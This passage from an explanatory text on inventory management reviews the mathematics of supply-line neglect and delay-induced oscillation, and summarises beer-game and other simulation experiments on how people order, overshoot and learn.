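| 13 | 3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 14 | 5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.3 | 0 |

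With β = 0, the manager orders 2 extra units in each of periods 0 to 3, because nothing has arrived and the gap is still 4. In period 4 the gap is 2, so they order 1 more. They have now ordered 9 extra units to cover a shortage of 4, so the surplus reaches 5. They then cut their orders for too long in the same way, which produces a shortage of 6 and then a surplus of just over 7. The swings grow even though nothing outside the shop has changed since the original shortfall.

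### How fast a manager can safely correct

The swings grow in this example because α is too large for the delay. Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, published the exact limit in a journal of population biology, and Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, restates it and proves a more general version. The gap dies away if and only if α is above 0 and below

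2 cos(Lπ/(2L+1))

The limit can be found by asking when the swings neither shrink nor grow. The gap must then follow a wave of constant height, such as e(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets the speed of the cycle. The change in this wave from one period to the next is

cos(ω(t+1)) − cos(ωt) = −2 sin(ω/2) × sin(ω(t+½))

According to the equation for the gap, this change must equal −α × cos(ω(t−L)). A sine wave is a cosine wave delayed by a quarter of a cycle. The two expressions therefore match when L + ½ periods make up a quarter of a cycle, so a whole cycle lasts 4L + 2 periods and ω is π/(2L+1). The heights of the waves must also match, so α is 2 sin(ω/2), or 2 sin(π/(4L+2)). This equals the cosine above, and the same form follows from the general theorem quoted in *A Note on Asymptotic Stability Conditions for Delay Difference Equations* (Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup, 2005). Faster waves can also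 fit the equation, but only at a larger α.

For example, if L = 1 and α = 1, a gap that starts at 4 follows the sequence 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 and then repeats this six-period cycle forever.

The condition for the manager never to overshoot is stricter: α must be no more than L^L/(L+1)^(L+1). *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) uses this bound in proving stability.

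| Delay L | Largest α without overshoot | Swings die out if α is below | Length of cycle at that limit (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 26 |

If a manager ignores the supply line and corrects half the gap each period, stock will therefore settle if orders arrive two periods late, but not if they arrive three periods late. A manager who has always done well with a quick supplier could get into trouble with a slower one without changing how they order.

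Responding cautiously can prevent overshooting, but it closes the gap slowly. With L = 3 and α = 0.1, the manager in the example never overshoots but takes until period 12 to reduce the gap from 4 to 1. The manager who counts the whole supply line reaches a gap of 1 in period 5.

### What counting the supply line changes

With β = 1, the manager responds to the gap in stock and supply line together. Call this gap p(t). A new order joins the supply line at once, and a delivery only moves goods from the supply line to the shelf, which leaves the total unchanged. Only ordering and selling change it, so

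p(t+1) = p(t) − α × p(t) = (1 − α) × p(t)

The delay no longer appears in the equation. The manager in the table orders 2 extra units, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, and the extra orders add up to 4, exactly the shortage. The gap on the shelf stays at 4 until period 3 because the orders take time to arrive. But the manager can correct the shortage at any speed up to α = 1 without overshooting. At α = 1, they order all 4 units at once and then go back to ordering what they sell.

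People may also count only part of the supply line. The manager in the middle column of the table gives it a weight of a third, about the average that Sterman estimated for players of his beer game. This manager still overshoots by 2.5 units, but each swing is smaller than the one before.

To see how much is enough, let u(t) be the extra amount that the manager orders in period t. By the next period, the gap in stock has shrunk by u(t−L), and the supply line has grown by u(t) − u(t−L). Putting both changes into the rule gives

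u(t+1) = (1 − αβ) × u(t) − α(1 − β) × u(t−L)

If αβ is at most 1, the sizes of the two multipliers add up to 1 + α(1 − 2β). When β is more than one half, this sum is less than 1, so the extra orders die away however long the delay is. *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"* (Warburton, Disney and colleagues, 2004) reaches the same threshold for a version in which orders flow continuously. The paper corrects a published formula that had underestimated the longest safe delay by a quarter, on average, in the simulated cases.

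Warburton and colleagues also point out that Sterman's rule is identical to a model that control engineers had developed for production. One company used that model to manage more than 6,000 products, so a manager who orders by this rule can do well if the weights are right. In the model, even a perfect forecast would not cure over-ordering. Customers' demand does not depend on how much the manager has in stock, so the forecast is outside the feedback loop that produces the swings.

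A manager who counts every order can still end up with the wrong inventory by misjudging the delay. If the widget retailer uses β = 1 but remembers the six-week delivery as four weeks, the target falls from 8,000 to 6,000. Since 6,000 widgets are always in transit, the shelf will settle at zero. *Stability analysis of constrained inventory systems with transportation delay* (Wang, Disney and Wang, 2012) calls this kind of error "inventory drift". It leaves a lasting shortage here, rather than the swings that come from ignoring the supply line.

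Wang and colleagues also studied what happens when orders cannot fall below zero. If the shop in the table sells 10 units a period, this limit starts to matter once the surplus passes 20, because correcting for half the surplus then takes away more than the whole normal order. For the short delays they analysed, the limit does not change which combinations of weights let the system settle. But for many of the other combinations, swings that would otherwise have grown without end can stay within bounds and continue for ever, either in a regular cycle or in a chaotic pattern that never repeats.

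### Whether people order this way

The calculations show what would happen to someone who followed the rule with a given α and β, but not whether anyone follows it. Swings in a manager's orders also don't prove that the manager ignored the supply line, because someone who counts the whole supply line but corrects more than twice the gap each period will also produce growing swings.

Sterman had already fitted the rule to the orders in his investment game, where it explained 85 per cent of the variance on average. But a rule that fits well on average can still describe some people badly. Barlas and Özevin, in *Analysis of Stock Management Gaming Experiments and Alternative Ordering Formulations*, object that the rule is linear, so doubling the gap always doubles the adjustment. They ran 48 games in which one person managed one stock. The screen showed the inventory, the supply line and customer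 demand, which doubled early in the game and later fell back in half the games.

Most players' inventories oscillated, but the players ordered in three different ways. Some changed their orders smoothly, as the linear rule predicts. Others switched between a large order and none. Still others ordered a constant amount for a long time and then suddenly placed a few large orders. The linear rule could not reproduce the last two patterns.

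Barlas and Özevin suggest several replacements. One makes the adjustment proportional to the cube of the gap. With α set at 1/500, as in one of their simulations, a gap of 10 units adds 2 to the order and a gap of 50 adds 250, so the manager reacts barely to small shortages and very strongly to large ones. Another lets α rise with the gap, and a third multiplies expected demand by a factor that depends on the gap. For players who alternate between large orders and none, they use a standard inventory management rule. The manager waits until stock plus supply line has fallen to a lower level, s, and then orders enough to bring the total up to a higher level, S. In a variant, the manager checks only at fixed intervals.

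These rules produce orders that look more like those of some players. The evidence is weaker than a statistical test would provide, because Barlas and Özevin compared graphs of selected games with simulations by eye and did not report how many players followed each pattern. They also leave open whether the difference matters for a whole industry, where many people's uneven orders might add up to a smooth total.

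They dispute the shape of the rule but not the role of the supply line. When their simulated managers ignored or underweighted the supply line, inventories oscillated under the new rules too. Under the rule with two levels, a manager who counted the whole supply line produced only a small zigzag, while one who counted 70 per cent of it produced clear waves. The cubic rule was even harder to keep steady, and could become unstable even when the manager allowed for everything on order.

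## The beer distribution game

The manager in the ordering rule had a supplier who always delivered on time, but a real supplier also has to order from someone and may run out. The beer distribution game puts four such managers in a supply chain. It began at MIT as a teaching exercise, and thousands of people had played it by the time Sterman turned it into an experiment in the 1980s.

### The rules

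A team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders it from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews it. On the original board, pennies stand for cases of beer and slips of paper carry the orders. At the start, each player has 12 cases in stock, and every step of the delays between players holds four cases or an order for four. Each week, all the players do the following:

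1. They take in the beer that has arrived and move the other shipments one step closer.
2. They read the order from their customer and ship as much of it as they can. Whatever they cannot ship becomes a backlog, which they still owe.
3. They record their stock or backlog and decide how much to order.

An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more to arrive, so a player waits four weeks, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks, one before brewing starts and two for brewing, and it can brew any amount.

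Each week, every case in stock costs $0.50 and every case owed costs $1. Each team aims to keep its total costs as low as possible. In Sterman's sessions, every player put a dollar into a kitty for the team with the lowest costs. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The leader announces a game of 50 weeks but stops it after about 36, so that nobody runs down their stock before the end.

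Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from week 5 onwards. Suppose the retailer orders what customers buy. The first order for eight cases arrives in week 9, and until then only four come in each week. The stock of 12 falls to 8, 4 and 0, and in week 8 the retailer owes customers four cases. From then on, deliveries match sales if the wholesaler can fill the orders. The retailer needs to order only four extra cases, once, to clear the backlog.

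### What Sterman's players did

In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week and factories' orders at 32. This growth in the variability of orders from one stage of a supply chain to the next is called the bullwhip effect. The table gives averages over the games. Variance measures how widely weekly orders spread around their average.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
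|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak order (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Factory orders had 5.5 times the variance of retail orders. Stocks ran out at the retailer first and then further up the chain, and each player ordered more as their stock fell. Backlogs usually peaked between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, stocks rose well above their starting levels, and orders collapsed. Teams spent an average of $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204.

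Sterman fitted his ordering rule to each player's decisions, and on average it accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in orders. The mean supply-line weight (β) was 0.34, so a typical player took account of about a third of the beer on order. He could estimate β for 40 players, and it was zero for nine of them and above two-thirds for only five.

Two factory managers show the difference this made. In the Grizzly team, the factory manager ignored beer already on order (a β of zero) and corrected about two-thirds of any shortage each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the manager ordered most of the missing beer three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases and its stock later reached 69, by which time the distributor wanted about five cases a week. In the Suds team, the distributor's orders rose even further, to 50. But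 the factory manager counted all the beer on order and corrected about a third of the gap each week, and the factory's orders rose by 15 per cent less than the distributor's.

After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell to between 0 and 12. Players at the factory and distributor tended to draw the biggest waves. They had some reason to blame the customers, since the orders reaching them had risen and then collapsed.

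These figures come from Sterman's 1987 working paper. His 1989 article seems to contain the same results. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, calculate from the article's figures that the variance of orders grew by factors of 1.77, 1.96 and 1.60 from stage to stage, as in the table above. A later paper puts the article's median β at 0.30, which is also the median of the individual estimates in the working paper.

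### The discarded games and the benchmark

Sterman collected 48 games, with 192 players, and discarded 37 of them because of errors in the players' records. Players kept these records by hand, and he used a computer model to check the arithmetic. He dropped any game in which a player's records were off by more than a few cases for more than a few weeks. Games with the largest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the 11 he kept probably make players look a little better than they were. Later researchers ran the game on computers, which do the bookkeeping, and still found the bullwhip effect.

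The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the best possible play, so Sterman set a benchmark by simulating teams that followed his ordering rule and searching for the settings with the lowest cost. He gave all four stages the same settings, except for a lower stock target at the factory. The teams with the lowest costs counted the whole supply line (β = 1) and corrected the whole gap every week (α = 1).

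A better strategy might cost less than $204, in which case the players did even worse than the comparison suggests. But Sterman chose the simulated managers' settings by replaying the game with the demand that actually occurred. The managers saw only what a player would see, but their stock target suited customers who buy eight cases a week, which no player could have known in advance. A sensible first-time player would probably spend more than $204. The factor of ten is therefore a rough guide, though hindsight alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

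### When players know the demand

Reasonable decisions can also cause a bullwhip effect. Firms may combine small orders into one large one, stock up while prices are low, or ask for more than they need when supplies are rationed. They may also raise their forecasts when sales jump. The game excludes the first three reasons, because ordering is free, prices never change and no supplier has two customers competing for its beer. But Sterman's players did not know that demand would rise only once, so some of their extra orders could have come from reasonable forecasts.

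Croson and Donohue ruled out that explanation by telling 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would buy between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. This stayed on the board throughout the game. When everyone knows the odds and they never change, the best policy is to order the same amount that was ordered from you, so orders should vary equally at every stage. Instead, the variance of orders rose in 82 per cent of the steps from one stage to the next.

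All 44 students gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. The ratio of the two average weights, β, was about 0.13. This is lower than Sterman's figure, so knowing the demand did not make people give more weight to beer on order.

In a second experiment, with 44 other students, a chart on each screen showed the stock or backlog of all four players. Croson and Donohue expected players to understand their deliveries better if they could see when a supplier had run out. They measured the variance of orders, not the cost to the teams.

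| Average variance of orders | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's stock hidden from the others | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| All stocks visible | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |

The chart barely changed the variance for retailers and wholesalers, but it cut the variance by about half for distributors and by more than a third for factories. It did not make players pay more attention to the supply line. Forty-two of the 44 still underweighted it, and β was about 0.15. Croson and Donohue suggest that players far from the customer used the chart to see their customers' shortages coming, and so were less surprised by large orders. If they are right, a firm that can share only some of its stock figures should start with those of its retailers.

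In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues made the task even simpler. Customers bought four cases every week, and the researchers told players this beforehand and kept the figure on every screen. Players took a quiz to check that they had understood. Everyone started with no stock, no backlog and the right amount of beer on order. A team would have incurred no costs if each member had ordered four cases every week.

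None of the ten teams managed this. Even after the researchers excluded two extreme teams, the largest weekly order from a factory averaged 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500. The median β was 0.08 and the median cost was $9,151. The variability of orders increased in 79 per cent of the steps up the chain. Demand never changed and everyone knew it, so neither a surprise nor a poor forecast of customer demand can explain these swings.

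In *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman analysed 240 players who had also been told that customers would always buy four cases. Only nine of them ordered four every week, and one ordered 40,000 cases in a single week. The median β was 0.16. Individual estimates of β were significantly below 1 for 83 per cent of players and not significantly above zero for 45 per cent. These estimates are imprecise, with a typical 95 per cent confidence interval covering about half the range from 0 to 1, so they are stronger evidence that most people neglect the supply line than of how much they neglect it.

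The two sets of players probably overlap. Sterman worked on both papers, the set-up was the same, and Croson and colleagues' experiments also had exactly nine players who always ordered four cases. The results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Phantom orders

Some of the enormous orders may have come from a different mistake called phantom ordering, which means asking for more than you need because you expect to receive only part of it. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains* (Oliva and Gonçalves, 2005) cites a 1924 description of retailers whose suppliers could fill only 80 per cent of their orders. The next season, a shop that wanted 90 units ordered 100.

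This can be sensible when several shops compete for the same goods, but in the beer game each supplier has one customer and every order eventually arrives. Dogan and Sterman looked for a form of this behavior that doesn't depend on competition. A player who normally keeps 16 cases on order may decide to keep 32 if the supplier runs out and delivery seems to take twice as long. The extra orders then lengthen the wait, which prompts more orders, as happened with the impatient diner in the small kitchen.

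Dogan and Sterman compared the usual ordering rule, in which players want a fixed amount on order, with one in which that amount rises as deliveries slow down. In general, the new rule described players' orders no better than the old one. But for 11 retailers, wholesalers and distributors whose orders the old rule had described badly, it raised the average share of variance explained from 24 to 56 per cent. The fit got worse again when the researchers held the expected delay at four weeks, so letting the expected delay vary seems to matter.

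The improvement was less certain for the five factory players whom the old rule had also described badly. This makes sense, because a factory's delay is always three weeks and cannot set off the spiral. But Dogan and Sterman picked out these players because the old rule had failed for them, so a more flexible rule could be expected to fit them better. Phantom ordering is a plausible explanation for a few extreme players, but it doesn't explain why most people underweight the supply line, since β stayed far below 1 under the new rule too.

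### Distrust of the other players

A player who knows that four cases is the right order may still doubt that everyone else knows it. After the games with constant demand, several players wrote that they had ordered extra to protect themselves against their teammates. One retailer had tried to keep four cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line". A factory player complained that incoming orders had jumped from 6 to 200 and back to 4.

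In this version, players start with no spare beer. A player who wants a small reserve must order more than four cases, which immediately puts the supplier into backlog. The supplier then orders more to recover, and if both ignore what is already on its way, the swings begin. So a little distrust could start the swings even if everyone understood the game.

Croson and colleagues tested this with three further versions, each with 40 players. In the second version, they told everyone the best rule, which was to order just enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders to 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. In the third, they announced the rule again, and each person played with three computer-controlled partners, knowing that these partners followed it. The fourth was the same as the first, but every player began with 12 cases in stock.

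| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | Median β | Median α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant demand announced | 15.7 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Best rule also announced | 5.4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Best rule announced, partners computer-controlled | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Constant demand announced, 12 cases in stock | 3.8 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Orders became much steadier in all three new versions. The figure for people with computer partners is more fairly compared with the figures for retailers in the other versions than with those above it, because both groups received constant orders. The retailers' median was 3.9 in the first version and 2.5 in the second.

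The reserve of 12 cases also reduced the median cost from $9,151 to $1,890, because storing the extra beer cost much less than the backlogs it prevented. Croson and colleagues compare players without a reserve to drivers who follow too closely and have to brake hard whenever the car in front slows down. The saving depends on the game's prices, since owing a case costs twice as much as storing one. A reserve could raise costs for goods that spoil or are expensive to store.

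These results are consistent with distrust, but they don't isolate its effect, because announcing the rule told players both what their partners should do and what to do themselves. The change from the second version to the third comes closest to testing trust alone, since everyone already knew the rule and the partners became completely reliable. That change's fall from 2.5 to 1.7 was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

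Distrust also doesn't explain why players first changed their orders. In the first version, 72 per cent of players ordered something other than four cases before anything unusual had happened to them. When their partners were computers, which they had no reason to distrust, 69 per cent still did so. β also did not rise significantly in any version, even though the announced rule explicitly required players to count outstanding orders.

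The other groups may have reacted less strongly to a shortage than the first. The fraction of the gap they corrected each week (α) was around a quarter, compared with 0.47 in the first group, though none of these differences reached the usual threshold for significance. If a player ignores the supply line and waits four weeks for delivery, swings die out only when α is below about 0.45, the limit derived earlier. The first group was near that limit and the others were well below it. When Croson and colleagues simulated a whole team with the first group's typical settings, the swings grew over the 48 weeks and cost $1,650. Reducing only α, to 0.28, lowered the cost to $1,332. People who trust their partners, or who have stock to spare, may therefore make the same mistake but do less damage because they react less strongly to shortages.

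### Whether players are minimising their own costs

Oliva and Gonçalves analysed 25 games played by first-year MBA students at Harvard, with two students sharing each position. Players ordered more as their stock fell, but only up to a limit, after which a bigger backlog did not lead to bigger orders. Sterman's rule has no such limit, so these players were steadier than it would predict. Oliva and Gonçalves had expected them to overreact to a backlog, which costs more than holding stock and brings complaints from the customer.

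Oliva and Gonçalves found no significant evidence that retailers, wholesalers or distributors took into account the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Someone who did would order less when a lot was already on the way, but in 92 of the 100 positions, orders rose and fell with the amount on the way. This may be because large orders add to that amount, and it does not mean that players wanted more beer because more was coming.

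Oliva and Gonçalves then simulated the players' policy and compared it with the policy that would minimize the costs of a player's own position, using the same information. The two policies had the same form and cost about the same, but the players generally aimed for more stock than they needed. Oliva and Gonçalves call this "satisficing", or settling for something good enough when the best is too hard to find. A player who keeps a generous reserve pays a little for storage and avoids expensive backlogs, while the supplier bears most of the cost of the uneven orders.

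This explains how four fairly moderate people can together produce an extreme result. It also fits Croson and Donohue's finding that distributors and factories ordered more steadily once they could see stocks further down the supply chain. On this view, the remedy is to change players' information and incentives. The players were supposed to minimise the team's costs, but each saw mainly their own.

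However, the comparison covers only policies that use the same information players did, which excludes the supply line. It can show that players used that information well, but not why they overlooked the beer on order. In the online version, they could not see this beer on a board, though they could have kept a tally. In Croson and colleagues' experiments, the information was available, and players still gave it little weight.

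Self-interest also can't explain how people played with computer partners. Ordering four cases every week would have kept the player's own costs at zero, along with everyone else's, but only nine of the 40 people did this.

### Students, executives and ranchers

Sterman's players included undergraduates, doctoral students and senior executives of a computer company. Most later experiments used students, so Croson and Donohue also ran their first version, with known random demand, with members of a professional association of logistics managers. They discarded one team because two of its players had colluded. Among the remaining 16 people, orders grew less from stage to stage than they had among students, but 15 of them underweighted the supply line, with a β of about 0.09. The group was small, many already knew the game and none were paid, so the results are weak evidence of how much experience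 helps, but they do show that experienced professionals can still make the mistake.

A larger sample comes from agriculture, where changing the supply takes about a year for pigs and three years for beef. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compiles ten years of games from a ranch management programme in Texas and an honours college in South Dakota. The more than 270 players did worse than Sterman's players. When they had too much stock, the younger honours students cut their orders more readily than the ranch managers. Turner and colleagues consider age as an explanation, but the groups also differed in occupation and in how their colleges had selected them. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that years of managing slow systems prepare people for the game.

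Sterman expects firms to overlook supply that is already on the way in markets such as commercial construction, where they know little about what their competitors have started building. He does not believe that individual managers in real firms forget what they themselves have ordered.

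## Simulations that vary delay, feedback and practice

In the beer game, a player's results depend partly on three other people. In single-player experiments, a computer runs the rest of the system, so researchers can lengthen a delay or strengthen a feedback loop and see whether people do worse. They can also have the same person play again to see whether practice helps.

### The investment game without its feedback

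In Sterman's investment game, the player orders capital for all the firms that produce it, and every order adds to the demand those firms must meet. A shopkeeper's orders for stock don't add to customer demand in this way. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman used the decisions of 49 players to work out how much trouble this feedback caused.

A player's score was the average gap between the sector's capacity and the production it needed, so low scores were better. The best possible score was 19. To achieve it, a player had to order heavily as soon as demand rose, let capacity climb to 630 units and bring the sector back to balance within five turns. The best player scored 78. The average score was 591, or 432 without one player whose capacity passed 27,000 units.

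On average, players corrected 55 per cent of the gap in capital each turn and 40 per cent of the gap in the supply line. These averages correspond to an α of 0.55 and a β of about 0.73 in the ordering rule. Sterman simulated a player with these weights and got large, repeated cycles like those of the real players. The cycles disappeared when he kept the same weights but stopped the player's orders from affecting total demand, which also made the delivery time constant.

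This agrees with the earlier calculation that a β above one half is enough to make extra orders die away when demand doesn't depend on them. The average player counted enough of the supply line to manage a shop's stock, but not enough to manage a sector whose own orders add to demand. But many players fell well short of that average. For 27 of the 49, the estimated weight on the supply line was zero or indistinguishable from zero. Players who corrected the gap in capital more aggressively and gave less weight to the supply line tended to score worse.

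The players' reactions also suggest they overlooked the feedback. Many were surprised when ordering more capital seemed to worsen the shortage, and again when demand collapsed just as they caught up with it.

The same oversight started a second cycle in most games. One player had a huge surplus from year 20 to year 56 and ordered nothing while it wore out. By year 58, capacity was down to 570 units and outside customers wanted 500. The player ordered 60 units to replace what was about to wear out, which should have kept capacity just above demand. But the player forgot that the sector also had to produce those 60 units. Demand rose to 560 as capacity fell to 510, and the shortage returned. A sector that supplies 500 units to others and replaces a tenth of its own capital needs a capacity K such that K = 500 + 0.1K, or about 556, so the player had aimed too low.

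### Changing the feedback and the delay separately

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the strength and delay of the feedback within one game. For 30 turns, the player adjusts a firm's production to keep inventory close to zero, but also pays for every change in production. One part of sales drifts at random by up to 20 units a turn. The other part depends on the player's production, either immediately or after two or four turns. Diehl told players the strength and delay before each game.

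Suppose production matches sales and the random part of sales then rises by 10 units. If production has no effect on sales, the player should make 10 more. If the strength of the effect is +0.6, those 10 units bring in another 6 sales, and production catches up only when it has risen by 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25. If the strength is −0.6, extra production reduces sales, and an increase of 10/(1 + 0.6), or 6.25, is enough. A player who treats sales as outside their control will therefore increase production too little when the effect is positive and too much when it is negative. With a four-turn delay, making 10 more will look exactly right for four turns.

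Nine students at MIT completed all 13 combinations. The table shows their average scores, adjusted for practice. A score is the lowest possible cost divided by the player's cost, so 1 is perfect.

| Delay | Strength −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Two turns | 0.45 | 0.67 | | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Four turns | 0.44 | 0.55 | | 0.66 | 0.49 |

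Strong feedback, whether positive or negative, hurt performance. Scores averaged 0.70 without feedback and just under 0.5 at either extreme, although the effect of positive feedback was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Delay made almost no difference. In games with feedback, scores averaged 0.55 with no delay or a two-turn delay, and 0.53 with a four-turn delay.

Nine players are too few to show that delay is harmless, especially since their results varied so much. In 41 per cent of games the player's cost was within 50 per cent of the minimum, but in four games it was more than 100 times the minimum. The scores also compare players with the best possible result under the same conditions, so they leave out any extra cost that even a perfect player would incur because of a delay.

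Many of the experiments on delay have found that it makes people perform worse. In one inventory game, delay was the only complication that lowered scores below those in the simplest version, and longer delays lowered them further. The kind of delay may matter. In an earlier game, from *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), new production reached the inventory at once and only its effect on sales was delayed, so players never had to wait for goods they had ordered.

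### A new product's boom and bust

Sales of a new product often grow faster and faster, then slump once most people who want one have bought it. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, built a game on this pattern. The player runs a firm against one computer-controlled competitor for ten simulated years, setting a price and a target for production capacity every quarter. Sales accelerate as recent buyers persuade others to buy, then drop to what people need to replace worn-out units when new customers run out. Capacity takes a year on average to reach its target, so a firm that waits for the slump before cutting back will be left with idle factories.

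One student's first game was typical. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million units in the twelfth quarter. The student had a large backlog and kept raising the capacity target, which reached 5 million in the sixteenth quarter. Capacity peaked at 3.7 million in the eighteenth quarter, just as orders hit their lowest point. The firm's losses reached $475 million.

Paich and Sterman gave the game to 122 students at MIT, most of whom played it five times. From one game to the next, they changed the strength of word of mouth and how often customers replaced the product. They compared the students with a simple rule that sets the price 25 per cent above cost and aims for enough capacity to serve half the market. The rule forecasts sales by projecting the latest growth rate and adjusts for any backlog. It doesn't account for market saturation, so Paich and Sterman expected the students to do better,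 but the rule earned more than the students in 87 per cent of games.

The students fell further behind the rule when feedback was strong. In the market with weak word of mouth and frequent replacement, they made an average profit of $605 million, against $922 million for the rule. When word of mouth was strong and customers seldom replaced the product, the students lost $121 million, while the rule made $229 million.

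The students improved with practice, earning 13 per cent of the rule's profit in the first game and 63 per cent in the fifth, although average profits did not rise between the fourth game and the fifth. Because the market kept changing, Paich and Sterman could also check whether the students were learning to handle strong feedback, but they found no sign of it. Experience raised profits in general but did not narrow the difference between easy and difficult markets.

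The students' decisions suggest why. With each game, they relied more on an idea of how big the market would be and less on current sales, but they still barely responded to sales growth. By Paich and Sterman's estimates, if industry sales grew by 10 per cent in a quarter, the average student in the fifth game raised the capacity target by about 1 per cent. The simple rule would have raised it by about 32 per cent, enough for nearly three more quarters of the same growth. Remembering that sales once peaked at 2 million units helps in a similar market, but the next product may sell half as many or twice as many.

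The students had better conditions for learning than most managers get. They saw the results of each decision immediately, had as much time as they wanted, earned bonus marks for profit, and made nearly 200 sets of decisions in a market with no randomness.

### A fishery with one owner

Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian system dynamics researcher, found that participants over-invested in a simulated resource even though each had sole control of it. Rivalry, the obvious explanation for overfishing, can't account for this result, because no one else could take what a participant left.

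A simple model shows how a lone owner could go wrong. Suppose a lake can support 1,000 tonnes of fish and the population grows each year by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000)

where S is the number of tonnes in the lake at the start of the year. A full lake has no room for growth, and an almost empty one has few fish to breed. Growth is greatest at 500 tonnes, when it reaches 100 tonnes a year. The owner starts with a full lake and buys enough boats to catch 120 tonnes a year.

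The catch exceeds the most the lake can replace in any year, so the stock keeps falling. It falls by 120 tonnes in the first year, 78 in the second, 57 in the third and only 21 in the tenth. An owner who projected this trend would expect the stock to level off soon. But growth weakens once the stock drops below 500 tonnes, and the losses increase again until the fish run out in the twenty-sixth year.

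An owner can also make this mistake for lack of information, so a depleted lake does not by itself show that its owner misunderstood accumulation. In another experiment with sole owners, participants lost much of a fishery's potential value when they did not know how many fish there were or how the population grew.

### What people learn from repeated games

In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez reject the view, which they attribute to Sterman, that people simply lack the mental ability to control systems with delays. They asked 20 people to play the distributor in the beer game 20 times each, making 1,040 weekly decisions per person. The computer played the other three positions and passed on whatever orders it received. Demand rose from four cases to eight, returned to four, fell to two and went back to four. The timing of each change varied by up to two weeks from game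 to game.

The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth. Half the players thought aloud during those three games. From the first game to the twentieth, their average number of references to the supply line rose from 2.1 to 6.6, and their comments about planning ahead rose from 0.5 to 7. References to their own stock or backlog fell from 16.9 to 5.3. A second group of 20 saw only the figures that mattered for the decision. Their first game cost $218, but by about the tenth game the original group was doing as well as they were.

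These players learned to take account of beer on order, which most people in single games do not. They may have learned less about delays in general. Every game used the same sequence of demand, so an experienced player could expect demand to fall after it rose to eight cases. The screen also showed what customers were buying from the retailer, which gave the distributor advance notice of larger orders. Fu and Gonzalez did not then test the players with a new pattern of demand or a longer delay. Paich and Sterman changed the conditions, and their students improved but got no better at handling the feature that made the task difficult. Together, the experiments show that practice helps people control the system they practise on, but give little reason to expect the skill to transfer to other systems.

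Sterman is less pessimistic than Fu and Gonzalez suggest. He compares the supply line to alcohol that a person has drunk but does not yet feel. Teenagers often misjudge it, but most people learn, because the effects follow quickly and the hangover is memorable. He doubts that managers learn in industries where learning would take longer than they stay in the job. A real distributor would need 20 years to place as many weekly orders as Fu and Gonzalez's players did.

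A delay can also make experience misleading. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) studied how the time between an action and its observed results impedes learning. This could happen, for example, when people misjudge how long the delay lasts. Suppose a factory alternates between 20 hours of maintenance one month and 10 the next, and maintenance affects breakdowns a month later.

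| Month | Maintenance (hours) | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Each month with 20 hours of maintenance leads to four breakdowns the following month, and each month with 10 hours leads to eight. A manager who compares maintenance with breakdowns in the same month will conclude that maintenance causes breakdowns, and more months of records will make the manager more confident. Someone who knows about the delay can compare each month's breakdowns with the previous month's maintenance and see from the same figures that more maintenance reduces breakdowns.

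### Whether paper tests predict control

If people lose control of stocks because they don't understand accumulation, those who do well on the bathtub and store problems should also be better at managing an inventory. Strohhecker knew of no earlier test of this prediction and ran a pilot with business students in Frankfurt, reported in *Does a Better Understanding of Accumulation Indeed Predict a Higher Performance*.

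The students first managed one product for 25 weeks. Orders took four weeks to arrive, and playing cards determined customer demand. The students tried to minimise the combined cost of storing goods, placing orders and missing sales. They then answered three sets of stock-flow problems, one of which was the store task with a bank in place of the store. On average, they got about 55 per cent of the answers right.

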